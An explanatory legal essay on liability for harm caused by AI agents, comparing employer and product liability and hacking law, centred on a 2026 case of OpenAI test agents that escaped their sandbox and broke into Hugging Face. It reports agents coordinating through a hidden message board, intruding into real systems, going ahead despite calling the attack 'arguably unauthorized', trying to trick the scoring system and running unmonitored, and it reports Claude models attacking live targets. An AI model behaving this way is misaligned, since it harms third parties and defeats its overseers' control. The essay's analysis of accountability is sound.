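# Should companies that run AI agents answer for harm as people and their employers do?

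## How the law holds people and companies to account for harm

Liability means having to answer in law for harm, by paying for it, being punished, or both. The rules developed around people and the organisations they run. AI agents now do some of the work that people do, with little supervision, and lawyers disagree about how far the rules fit when an agent causes harm.

In an invented case, an accounting firm tells its bookkeeper to pay the overdue bills of one client, a restaurant, by Friday. The restaurant's account doesn't have enough money. The bookkeeper also has access to the account of another client, a florist, and uses the whole £40,000 in it to pay the restaurant's suppliers, knowing that the florist has not agreed. The restaurant then goes bust, and the money can't be recovered. The firm had chosen the bookkeeper carefully and supervised the work as closely as any good firm would.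 Its contract with the florist promised only reasonable care.

Suppose the firm had given the job to an AI agent, which it had tested and monitored just as carefully. The agent runs into the same shortfall, finds the same access and empties the same account, costing the florist the same £40,000. Nobody at the firm told it to take the money.

### Agents and the people behind them

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss?* explains that an agent can use tools and carry out a task, while other AI systems only produce content or recommendations. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, gives the example of an agent told to book a holiday on a budget. The agent breaks the job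 into steps, picks a place, buys the flights through a web browser and downloads the boarding passes. It might also negotiate over the room with the hotel's AI agent. In another example from the paper, the agents of two competing companies collude on price without either company knowing.

The developer is the company that trained the model. The operator is the company or person who sets the agent running and can stop it, whether in a test or in public use. The user gives the agent a task or deals with it as a customer. In the invented case, the developer is an AI laboratory, the operator is the accounting firm, the user is whichever employee typed in the instruction about Friday, and the florist is the person who got hurt. One company can fill more than one role. Penningtons' *AI liability enters the real world* describes a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test and broke into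 the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI was both developer and operator in that case.

Real supply chains are often longer. The Law Commission imagines a medical diagnosis tool ordered by a healthcare provider. A contractor adapts a general-purpose model that another company trained, a data specialist prepares the extra training material, and a software company writes the program around it. The healthcare provider can stop using the tool but may have had little control over its design, while the data specialist may have shaped it considerably without ever meeting a patient. The EU's AI Act has its own labels for some of these roles and puts duties on "providers" and "deployers", as Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* notes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this spread of responsibility among the reasons to doubt whether existing liability law can cope with AI.

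### Compensation, punishment and penalties

The florist's first concern is the £40,000. In a civil claim, the person harmed seeks compensation from whoever is responsible, and has to prove the case only on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not). Compensation moves the loss off the victim, and the prospect of paying it gives people a reason to take care.

Criminal liability exists to condemn and punish. The state prosecutes and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and a conviction can bring a fine or prison. Because the punishment can be severe, society mostly reserves criminal liability for people who broke the law deliberately, according to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers. The bookkeeper, who knew whose money it was, could face a charge of theft or fraud.

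Regulatory penalties enforce rules meant to prevent harm, so a public authority can often act before anyone is harmed. For example, New York's governor signed a law in October 2026 that forbids certain "unsafe" features when a companion chatbot talks to a child. A violation can bring a penalty of up to $25,000, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). The state's attorney general enforces the law, and the company may also have to shut the chatbot down and destroy data, according to Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). Similarly, a regulator of accountants might fine a firm for giving one bookkeeper unchecked access to two clients' accounts, even if no money had moved.

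### The grounds of liability

In most civil cases over accidental harm, the claimant has to show negligence, a failure to take the care that a reasonable person or company would have taken. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message is negligent. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* breaks the test into parts: the defendant owed the victim a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and so caused foreseeable harm. The court measures the defendant's conduct against that standard, called the standard of care, and a defendant who meets it does not have to pay, however bad the outcome.

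Foreseeability is difficult to apply to AI agents. An agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that its user cannot always foresee them. The Law Commission considers foreseeability less of an obstacle. Its example is a household robot that passes an enormous number of safety tests and then injures an infant while cleaning, for reasons nobody can discover. English courts do not require the exact mechanism of harm to have been foreseeable, and a machine moving about the house poses some foreseeable risk to a child, however small. The makers may still escape liability, because they took every reasonable precaution and so breached no duty.

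Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm however careful they were. In many US states, a dog's owner pays for a bite even if the dog had never bitten anyone before. Such rules are exceptions, and the victim normally bears harm that arises without fault. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* says that in English law such harm normally "lies where it falls".

Vicarious liability makes one party liable for another's wrong even if the first was not at fault. If a delivery driver carelessly knocks somebody down while making deliveries, the employer has to pay compensation. An English judge held in 1834 that an employer is liable for a cart driver who strays from the route while on the employer's business, but not for one "going on a frolic of his own". Modern English courts ask how closely the wrong relates to the job, and they can hold an employer liable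 even for an employee's deliberate deceit. The bookkeeper used access that came with the job to take the florist's money while paying a client's bills, so the firm would very probably have to repay it.

Product liability falls on the maker or seller of a defective product. If a new toaster catches fire and burns down the kitchen, the family can claim from the manufacturer without finding out which worker on the production line made the mistake. European countries, including the UK, adopted rules of this kind from the 1980s. The Law Commission explains that this was partly to put responsibility on those in the supply chain who can best reduce the harm and insure against it. In Britain these strict rules cover death, personal injury and damage to private property, but not financial loss alone. Software may also fall outside product liability. Whittaker reports that an AI system that is purely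 software is unlikely to count as "goods" under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, and according to *Operational Agency* (2026), American courts often refuse to class software as a product.

For most crimes, the prosecution must prove both a harmful act and a mental element (*mens rea*), which is the intention, knowledge or recklessness that the offence requires. A traveller who takes someone else's suitcase from an airport carousel, believing it to be their own, is not a thief. Recklessness means taking an unreasonable risk while aware of it. Just Security illustrates this with the case of Marjorie Knoller, who kept two large, aggressive dogs in a Californian apartment building. She disregarded repeated warnings and some 30 incidents, and kept walking the dogs unmuzzled until they killed a neighbour. A jury convicted her of murder and manslaughter, and the state's supreme court later held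 that the murder charge depended on whether she was aware of endangering life. An owner whose dog had never caused trouble might owe the victim's family money, but would be unlikely to be guilty of murder.

### Why nobody can sue or prosecute the agent

All these rules need a defendant, and an AI agent cannot be one. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too?* defines legal personhood as the recognised ability to bear rights and obligations within a legal system. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, divides legal persons into natural persons, who are human beings, and juridical persons, most commonly companies. Juridical persons can also include temples in India and a river in New Zealand.

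No legal system yet treats an AI system as a legal person. Saudi Arabia announced citizenship for a robot called Sophia in 2017, which Chesterman considers a publicity stunt. That year the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause, but the idea never became law. Chesterman objects that an electronic person that owns nothing could not pay for the damage, and its manufacturer could blame it to avoid liability. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have ruled out AI personhood by statute. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) calls such bans premature because an advanced agent with its own goals and property might obey the law for fear of losing that property. But it also says that today's language models probably should not be legal persons.

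So the florist has to find a person or company to sue. A company that blames its software is unlikely to succeed with that defence. Frankfurt Kurnit describes a Canadian case in which an airline's chatbot gave wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and held the airline liable. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from pleading that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Even when a company can't use that defence, the florist still needs a legal ground for the claim. The Law Commission uses the term "liability gap" for a harm for which no person is liable. It also observes that nobody is liable for plenty of the harm people do, so a gap calls for reform only where it defeats the purposes of imposing liability.

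### What parity could mean

Parity is the claim that an operator should face consequences comparable to those for the same harm done by people. The claim is incomplete unless it specifies whether the operator is being compared with the person who did the act, that person's employer, or a company whose ordinary product did the harm. The outcome of the florist's case differs with each comparison.

If the law treats the operator like the person who did the act, the accounting firm takes the bookkeeper's place. It owes the florist £40,000 and can also face a charge of theft or fraud. This requires attribution, a legal rule that counts one party's act or state of mind as another's. The act is easier to attribute than the state of mind. A court would have to decide what in the software corresponds to the bookkeeper's knowledge that the florist had not agreed, and the existing rules for attributing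 crimes to companies generally require a human being to have that knowledge.

If the law treats the firm operating the agent like an employer, the firm pays the florist in full even though it chose and supervised the agent well, and nobody accuses it of theft. In the human version, the bookkeeper could still be prosecuted. An agent can't be, so this kind of parity compensates the florist without punishing anyone.

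Under current English law, a company does not appear to be vicariously liable for harm done by its AI agent. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that works on how English law applies to new technology, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. According to the summary in Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), they conclude that a party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable. Clifford Chance's *Who is responsible for agentic AI?* identifies the same obstacle, since an employer's liability depends on an employee's and an AI agent has none. The statement does recognise that some duties cannot be delegated, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. A hospital would probably have to pay for harm that an AI tool did to a patient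 even if the decision to use the tool was not careless. It is less clear that bookkeeping for a florist would involve such a duty. The statement does not bind the courts, though Mishcon de Reya expects them to consult it.

If the law treats the operator like a company whose ordinary product did the harm, the florist probably gets nothing. Strict product liability does not cover purely financial loss, and the agent may not count as a product because it is only software. The florist would therefore have to prove negligence, and this firm was careful. A prosecutor would also be unable to show a guilty mind.

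Product liability can, however, be stricter on a company than an employer's liability for its staff. In the Law Commission's example, a household robot injures an infant. If a human cleaner had caused the same injury despite taking every reasonable care, the cleaner would owe nothing. Neither would the cleaner's employer, who is vicariously liable only if the cleaner did wrong. The robot's manufacturer could still owe compensation if the robot was defective.

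There are four competing positions on when the operator of an AI agent should be liable for harm the agent causes. Supporters of equal treatment think the operator should be liable in the same way that people and their employers are for the same harm. One model for this is Anat Lior's analogy between AI systems and employees, which *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) cites. Defenders of fault-based liability think operators should be liable only for their own fault, because negligence and product liability already provide the basic legal tools, as *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues. Advocates of lighter liability would protect operators from some claims so that fear of lawsuits does not hold back useful inventions. Advocates of a stricter standard would make operators pay even where a careful person would owe nothing. *Acting with AI* (2026) names David Vladeck as a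 leading advocate of this position and cites his argument that strict liability may be the only stable way to allocate the losses from advanced AI.

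## The 2026 intrusions by OpenAI's agents and what followed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, just as nobody at the invented accounting firm told its agent to empty the florist's account. But the accounting firm had been careful, and California is now suing OpenAI, alleging that it was careless.

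### The intrusion

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran them without some of the safeguards it applies to its public products. Each agent was supposed to work alone in an isolated environment without internet access.

According to OpenAI's August 26 account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that agents in earlier training runs had found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. By July 4 the agents had generated so much activity that an internal service crashed. OpenAI's security team made repairs and the hacking tests resumed, but the leaders handling the crash did not know that agents had been communicating or what that might mean. By July 8 the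 agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet again.

Agents stuck on their tasks began looking elsewhere for the answers and guessed that Hugging Face might have them. By July 11 they were running commands on its servers, and over that weekend they spread to several parts of its internal network. About 1,200 agents used the improvised message board that week, and about 700 joined the attack, according to Greenblatt (2026) of Redwood Research, an AI safety group that investigated the incident.

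*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* puts the whole campaign at about four and a half days, of which the agents spent about two and a half inside Hugging Face's systems. Some reports give the longer figure for the attack and others the shorter. The agents accessed five customer datasets whose names and files suggested a connection with the test. They also reached an internal database, passwords and keys for the company's services, and some of its source code. OpenAI has said that the incident did not affect customer data, but it was referring to its own customers. The agents gained nothing from this, because most of them already had the answer the test required and wrongly believed that the grading software would also check how they had found it.

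Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, reported it to law enforcement, and made it public on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company could tell from a log of more than 17,000 events that an AI agent system had carried out the attack, but it did not know whose. On July 19 a security alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own network, which the agents were by then attacking too. OpenAI linked this to the attack on Hugging Face the next day and publicly admitted its role on July 21, calling the intrusion "an unprecedented cyber incident" (OpenAI, 2026). A week later it added that the agents had also got into four accounts on four other online services.

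### What OpenAI concedes about its own conduct

Admissions in OpenAI's August account would help anyone trying to prove negligence. The company had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous plans. It used the software on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the intrusion. OpenAI estimates that the version it runs now would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs.

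OpenAI made these measurements after the event, when it knew what to look for, so they don't prove that a careful company would have had equally good monitoring in July. OpenAI had tested the isolated environment beforehand, and the agents escaped through flaws that were unknown at the time. It also had a reason for removing some safeguards, since a test can't measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to. But that reason doesn't apply to monitoring, because OpenAI could have watched the agents' reasoning without making the test any easier or harder.

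The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, which provides unusual evidence. One agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and still favoured it as a way to reach the goal. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until a different agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. Others refused to take part, and one called the intrusion "clearly unethical". If an employee had written the "arguably unauthorized" note, a prosecutor could use it as evidence of a guilty mind. But an agent wrote it, and OpenAI had no monitor reading it at the time.

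The security expert Marcus Hutchins made a similar point in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. A hacker has to break in knowingly to commit the crime, he observed, which is one reason hacking law fits an AI operator badly. Hutchins also thought that OpenAI's first statement read like publicity. He said that someone who had committed the same hack themselves would have had lawyers write the announcement, not a marketing team.

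Most of what the public knows about events inside OpenAI comes from OpenAI. The main outside check is a 91-page analysis by Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published the same day as OpenAI's 37-page technical report, according to Fortune (2026). The investigators studied how the agents behaved. Greenblatt reports that within four hours the agents had worked out a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task, and that they then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting it. These findings support OpenAI's explanation of why the agents went to Hugging Face, but do not show whether the company took enough care.

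### Incidents at other companies

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to search its own records. It reported the results on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude had got into real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the internet was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment.

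The three Claude models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real. One recognised that it was attacking a real company but continued, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another considered that its target might be real, but again concluded that it was in a simulation and published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. The newest model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warned against reading too much into three isolated cases. It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' values, and said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

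By July 30, Anthropic had managed to contact two of the organisations that Claude had broken into, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Without Anthropic's review they might never have found out, and victims can't make a claim over an intrusion they don't know about.

Meta disclosed an incident of its own in early August, after a press report. In a statement carried by the Florida radio station WDBO, Meta said that a "misconfiguration" during testing by Irregular had given one of its models access to the internet, and that the model had then exploited a weakness in another company's service. Meta said it was investigating and would publish a report.

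In another case, a public body was running the agent, and Anthropic was only its developer. On August 4 the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had given the model internet access on purpose.

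Further incidents involving OpenAI came out later. Fortune (2026) reported in September that a swarm of the company's agents had hijacked a German wiki site earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured staff.

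California alleges in the introduction to its lawsuit that OpenAI's agents also attacked foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information, but it does not name the governments.

### How Hugging Face and the authorities responded

Hugging Face chose not to sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked OpenAI for a complete record of what the agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing power, which TechSpot reports was for developers and researchers working on new cybersecurity tools. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by late July, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. The two companies still investigated the intrusion together, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face special access to its models to help it strengthen its defences.

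In an August 2 interview in CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), the presenter asked Delangue whether the attack was a crime. Delangue did not answer yes or no, but said Hugging Face had gone to the authorities because companies have to report such attacks. He then compared an AI agent to a dishwasher, which runs unattended and can leak if something goes wrong. In his view, OpenAI's engineers had built an autonomous system and made some mistakes. But he said that cyberattacks must stay illegal and that the companies behind the agents must be accountable for them, because otherwise everyone would face them all the time.

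Since Hugging Face isn't suing, its case won't resolve whether the operator has to compensate the victim, which was the question that mattered most to the florist. Public authorities are leading the response, and they mainly want to prevent similar intrusions.

On August 3 the attorneys general of 15 states, including Iowa, Alabama, Florida and Texas, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In the letter, which the Iowa Attorney General (2026) signed first, they argued that OpenAI "may have violated State and federal law", and mentioned consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. They told the company to preserve 11 categories of documents and to protect whistleblowers. They also demanded that it stop all tests that prompt its models to carry out advanced attacks until it showed that it could run them safely. The letter relies heavily on press reports and does not bind OpenAI as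 a court order would. It matters mainly because the states could sue, and a court could then penalise OpenAI if it had destroyed evidence.

On August 3, the chairman and the senior opposition member of the US House subcommittee on cybersecurity announced that they had asked Altman for a briefing, according to MLex's *US Congress calls on OpenAI to explain AI security incident* (2026). The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), which is responsible for Australia's cybersecurity, had already issued a public notice about the Hugging Face intrusion on July 24. The notice presented the intrusion as a sign of both the opportunities and the risks of more capable agents.

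California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went furthest. He announced an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, on September 30. None of these steps was a criminal charge, and the lawsuit that followed is civil.

### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on November 16. One of the two legal claims in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is unfair competition, under a California law that forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state argues that OpenAI misled its customers and the public by promising strict controls and constant oversight while running dangerous tests without them.

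The second claim is public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. A typical example is a factory that pollutes a river. California argues that experiments like OpenAI's endanger anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer, and that the public should not have to pay for protection against them.

The complaint refers to "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face", as if the company had done the hacking itself. But the argument is based on what people at OpenAI decided and overlooked, not on treating the agents' acts as OpenAI's, so it would make sense even to someone who thinks operators should answer only for their own fault.

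Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction. By his account, OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and knew its models could behave destructively and deceptively. He says it still removed their safeguards, put them in a flawed environment and missed weeks of signs that they had got out. OpenAI can answer that nobody knew about the flaws the agents used, but the state's argument does not require anyone to have predicted the exact route. The Law Commission reasons the same way about its household robot.

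OpenAI's own account supports much of this. The company admits that it reduced the safeguards, that its monitors were not running and that staff saw early signs in May. It has not admitted the state's allegations that it deceived people or that its culture puts growth ahead of safety.

The two sides also differ on how OpenAI found out. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its August account, OpenAI says its own alert led to the discovery and it then notified Hugging Face. Either way, the agents had entered Hugging Face's systems more than a week before OpenAI found out.

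Bonta also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The total does not measure how serious the incidents were. OpenAI said in late July that it had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face attack, but its review was unfinished and it had not yet confirmed the hijacking of the German wiki. Bonta accuses the company of refusing to detail all the incidents it knows about and of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

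The state wants an injunction, a court order to stop the alleged unlawful practices, and a further order to remove the danger to the public. It also wants OpenAI to return any money it obtained improperly, give up any profits from the violations (disgorgement), and pay a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalties would come to $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total would be far larger if it counted every customer who relied on a misleading promise.

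The court orders could cost OpenAI much more than the penalties. Local governments in California brought a public nuisance claim against makers of lead paint, and the companies agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million towards dealing with the hazard. An order that restricted how OpenAI tests its models could also slow its research.

OpenAI replied that it was working on the problem and that the suit targets something "every major AI lab" faces, according to the summary in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta give this reply some support, but they are a weaker answer to the charge of carelessness, because a whole industry can be careless at once. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for losing barges in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though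 most other owners did not supply radios either.

The facts also limit the comparison with other laboratories. Anthropic's models went through a connection that people had left open by mistake, while OpenAI's broke out of an environment meant to hold them, weeks after staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission. Other laboratories' conduct also has no bearing on whether OpenAI misled the public about its own safeguards.

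## Why the same intrusion may be a crime for a person but not for an operator

At a US Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, the law professor Paul Ohm said that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the long reports on the Hugging Face intrusion would make them read like an indictment that contained the defendant's confession (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). In August, the congressman Ted Lieu had similarly said that the agents' conduct would be a felony if a human had done it (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026, *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch*). Both are probably right about the human. But a hacker has to break in knowingly to commit the crime, as Marcus Hutchins pointed out, and it's hard to find anyone at OpenAI who did so knowingly.

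### What the hacking statutes require

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, which in practice covers any computer connected to the internet. Its broadest offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. Reading a file is enough, even if the intruder changes nothing. Other offences deal with damage, which the Act defines as impairing data, a program or a system, so crashing a server counts. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 similarly separates unauthorised access (section 1) from impairing a computer or its data (section 3).

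| Offence | State of mind about getting in | State of mind about damage | Longest prison term for a first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFAA (a)(2), obtaining information | Intends to access the computer without authorisation | No damage needed | 1 year, or 5 in more serious cases, such as hacking for profit |
| CFAA (a)(5)(A), intentional damage | Knowingly sends a program, code or command | Intends it | 10 years |
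| CFAA (a)(5)(B), reckless damage | Intends to access the computer without authorisation | Reckless | 5 years |
| CFAA (a)(5)(C), other damage | Intends to access the computer without authorisation | None needed, but the victim must suffer both damage and loss | 1 year |
| UK section 1, unauthorised access | Intends to get access and knows it is unauthorised | No damage needed | 2 years |
| UK section 3, impairing a computer | Knows the act is unauthorised | Intends it or is reckless | 10 years |

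The five- and ten-year prison terms for damage under the CFAA apply only when the harm is serious enough, such as when victims lose at least $5,000 within a year. Repeat offenders can get up to 20 years, and someone who kills by deliberately damaging a computer can get life. For a felony, a court can also fine a person up to $250,000 and a company up to $500,000, or twice the gain or loss if that is more.

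The CFAA's recklessness clause applies only to someone who intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and then recklessly caused damage. Some lawyers think this clause may already cover operators. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that a company takes a known risk when it disables a model's safeguards, tells it to exploit software flaws and leaves it some connection to the internet. That may well be reckless, but a prosecutor who proved that OpenAI ignored the danger of an escape would still have to prove that somebody intended the unauthorised access. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

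Congress deliberately left out careless access. The 1984 version of the law covered people who "knowingly" accessed a computer without authorisation. In 1986 Congress changed the word to "intentionally", and a Senate report explained that it wanted to exclude access that was "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless". Similarly, Johnson reports that under Justice Department policy, federal prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant was aware, at the time, of the facts that made the access unauthorised.

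A victim can also sue under the CFAA, but must prove a violation of the same provisions, including the mental element. The victim must also show one of several listed kinds of harm, usually losses of at least $5,000 within a year, which can include the cost of investigating the intrusion and restoring the system. The Act rules out claims for the negligent design or manufacture of software, so a victim can't use it to sue a developer merely for building an unsafe agent. If Hugging Face had wanted to sue OpenAI for carelessness, ordinary negligence would have been the more natural claim.

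Under section 3 of the British statute, "doing an act" includes "causing an act to be done", so the law treats a person who sends a program to do the damage like one who types the commands. An operator that starts an agent arguably causes what the agent then does. If the agent wrecks a database, the prosecution can rely on the operator's recklessness about damage of that kind, but it must also prove that the operator knew the act was unauthorised when doing it or causing it. Section 1 likewise requires the defendant to know that the access is unauthorised. A British prosecutor would therefore have much the same difficulty as an American one.

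### Three defendants, one intrusion

Suppose a professional body sets a hacking exam on a practice network and stores the answers with a hosting company. Someone gets into the company's servers through an unpatched flaw, copies the answers and then crashes a service. The company spends $60,000 investigating and repairing the damage.

A candidate who breaks into the servers while working alone at home commits the American information offence and the section 1 offence in Britain, because the candidate meant to enter, knew that nobody had given permission and obtained information. If the candidate also knew that the commands might bring the service down and ran them anyway, the reckless damage offences apply in both countries. All of these offences apply even if the candidate only wanted to pass an exam, because none of them requires a wish to hurt the hosting company.

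Now suppose the candidate works for a security firm that has told its staff to take the exam and stay inside the practice network. The candidate breaks into the hosting company anyway, hoping a high score will help the firm win customers. The candidate meets every element of the crime that the lone intruder did, and it makes no difference that the firm didn't ask for the break-in.

The firm could be guilty too. Under American federal law, a company answers for a crime that an employee commits in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, and courts have convicted companies even when the employee disobeyed instructions. The US Supreme Court accepted the principle in 1909, in a case about a railway that gave illegal discounts. English law is narrower and generally requires somebody senior to be guilty. But American prosecutors seldom charge a firm whose employee broke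 its rules, so the employee would probably stand trial alone. In a typical recent year, federal courts have sentenced more than 60,000 people and only around a hundred organisations.

In the last version, the firm gives the exam to an AI agent and tells it to stay inside the practice network. The agent breaks into the hosting company just as the employee did. The hosting company loses the same files and will pay the same $60,000.

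A firm's guilt normally depends on an employee's, so the prosecutor has to start with a person. The engineer who started the agent and the manager who approved the exam both meant the agent to attack the practice network, which was allowed. Neither intended to enter the hosting company's servers or knew that the agent was doing so. Even if the agent wrote down that the servers were off limits, nobody at the firm read the note. Since no employee is guilty, the firm normally wouldn't be either.

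This is why Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" under current law. Bailey's view doesn't bind today's prosecutors, but he helped write the department's policy on when to charge security researchers under the Act.

### When an operator knows enough to be guilty

Using an agent doesn't make an operator immune. *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory from the American law firm Alston & Bird, covers three situations. In one, a user who tells an agent to break into a company is guilty in the ordinary way, because the agent is only the means. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 mostly concerns users like this. It directs the Justice Department to give priority to hacking cases that involve AI, but doesn't create any new offence.

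Criminal liability is less certain for a user who gives a vague instruction to an agent with known hacking skills. A court would have to decide whether the break-in was so predictable that the user can fairly be said to have knowingly taken part. The hardest case to prosecute is one in which an agent does something neither its developer nor its operator anticipated. Alston & Bird add that earlier warnings, disabled safety controls or excessive permissions could change that assessment. OpenAI's tests fall between the last two situations. The company told its agents to hack, but only the targets in the test, and staff had seen earlier agents reach the internet.

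A prosecutor might try to establish knowledge through the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats people as knowing a fact they deliberately avoided learning. The US Supreme Court set a demanding test in *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case. The defendant must have believed that the fact was highly probable and taken deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A manager who turned off an agent's monitoring because it kept reporting break-ins would probably meet the test. OpenAI has admitted that it did not run its monitoring software on these tests, but that isn't enough to show wilful blindness, since a company can leave a monitor off through carelessness.

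Each new incident weakens the defence of ignorance, however. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in cybersecurity and AI, told Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it didn't know its agents might behave this way. A company that has seen several escapes does know that another is possible, and it may be reckless to run the next test without better precautions. But the argument proves less than Kajunju suggests, because knowing that an agent might break into somebody's computer is different from knowing that it is doing so. An engineer who saw the agent inside the hosting company's servers, stopped it and then restarted it would have had the second kind of knowledge.

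Much depends on what people knew. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to reduce an agent's safeguards, along with the risk assessment and the names of those who approved the decision, because such a record can help rebut a charge of recklessness. But if the assessment predicted an escape and the company went ahead without acting on it, the record would give the prosecutor proof that the company knew of the danger.

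An agent's independence has so far been a weak defence for an operator that intended the access. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser with an agent that logged into customers' Amazon accounts and shopped for them. The customers had agreed to this, but Amazon had told Perplexity to stop. According to Alston & Bird, the court found that Amazon was likely to succeed on some of its claims and ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued, though the order is on hold during an appeal. The judge applied the hacking statute without asking whether a human had directed each visit. The case differs from OpenAI's because Perplexity designed Comet to enter those accounts and knew Amazon objected, whereas OpenAI did not design its tests to enter Hugging Face.

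### Which of the differences is a double standard

A person who lacks the required state of mind isn't guilty of hacking either. Companies often hire security testers to break into their systems. If a client gives a tester the wrong network address, the tester may break into a stranger's server while honestly believing it belongs to the client. The stranger might sue the tester for carelessness, but the tester has committed no crime under the CFAA or the Computer Misuse Act. Something similar happened when Anthropic told Claude it was in a simulation but the targets were real.

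The law treats the lone intruder and the operator differently because only the intruder knew about the break-in. It would make the same distinction between two people, so this isn't a double standard. Ohm's experiment is persuasive because it quietly changes this fact. Once "OpenAI employee" replaces "AI agent", the reports describe a person who planned the break-in, but the prosecution has no human plan to point to. Ohm seems aware of the difficulty. In Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), he says that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, could limit the use of hacking law in some cases.

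The difference between the two versions of the security firm case is harder to justify. In both, the firm gave the same instruction, stood to gain the same benefit and harmed the same victim. American law exposed the firm to conviction, however careful it had been, when an employee did the work, but not when an agent did, even though the firm was no more careful with the agent. Lawmakers never chose this result, because they wrote the rules when only a human being could decide to break into a computer and could assume that a court would always have a human mind to judge.

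Prosecutors seldom charge a firm over a disobedient employee, so a firm that replaces its employees with agents escapes a risk that was already small. The bigger change is that nobody faces prison. The threat of prison discourages employees from hacking even when their employer isn't watching, at no expense to the employer. The threat has no obvious effect on an agent. Any restraint has to come from the companies that train and run the agent, and hacking law gives them little reason to provide it as long as they don't know what the agent is doing.

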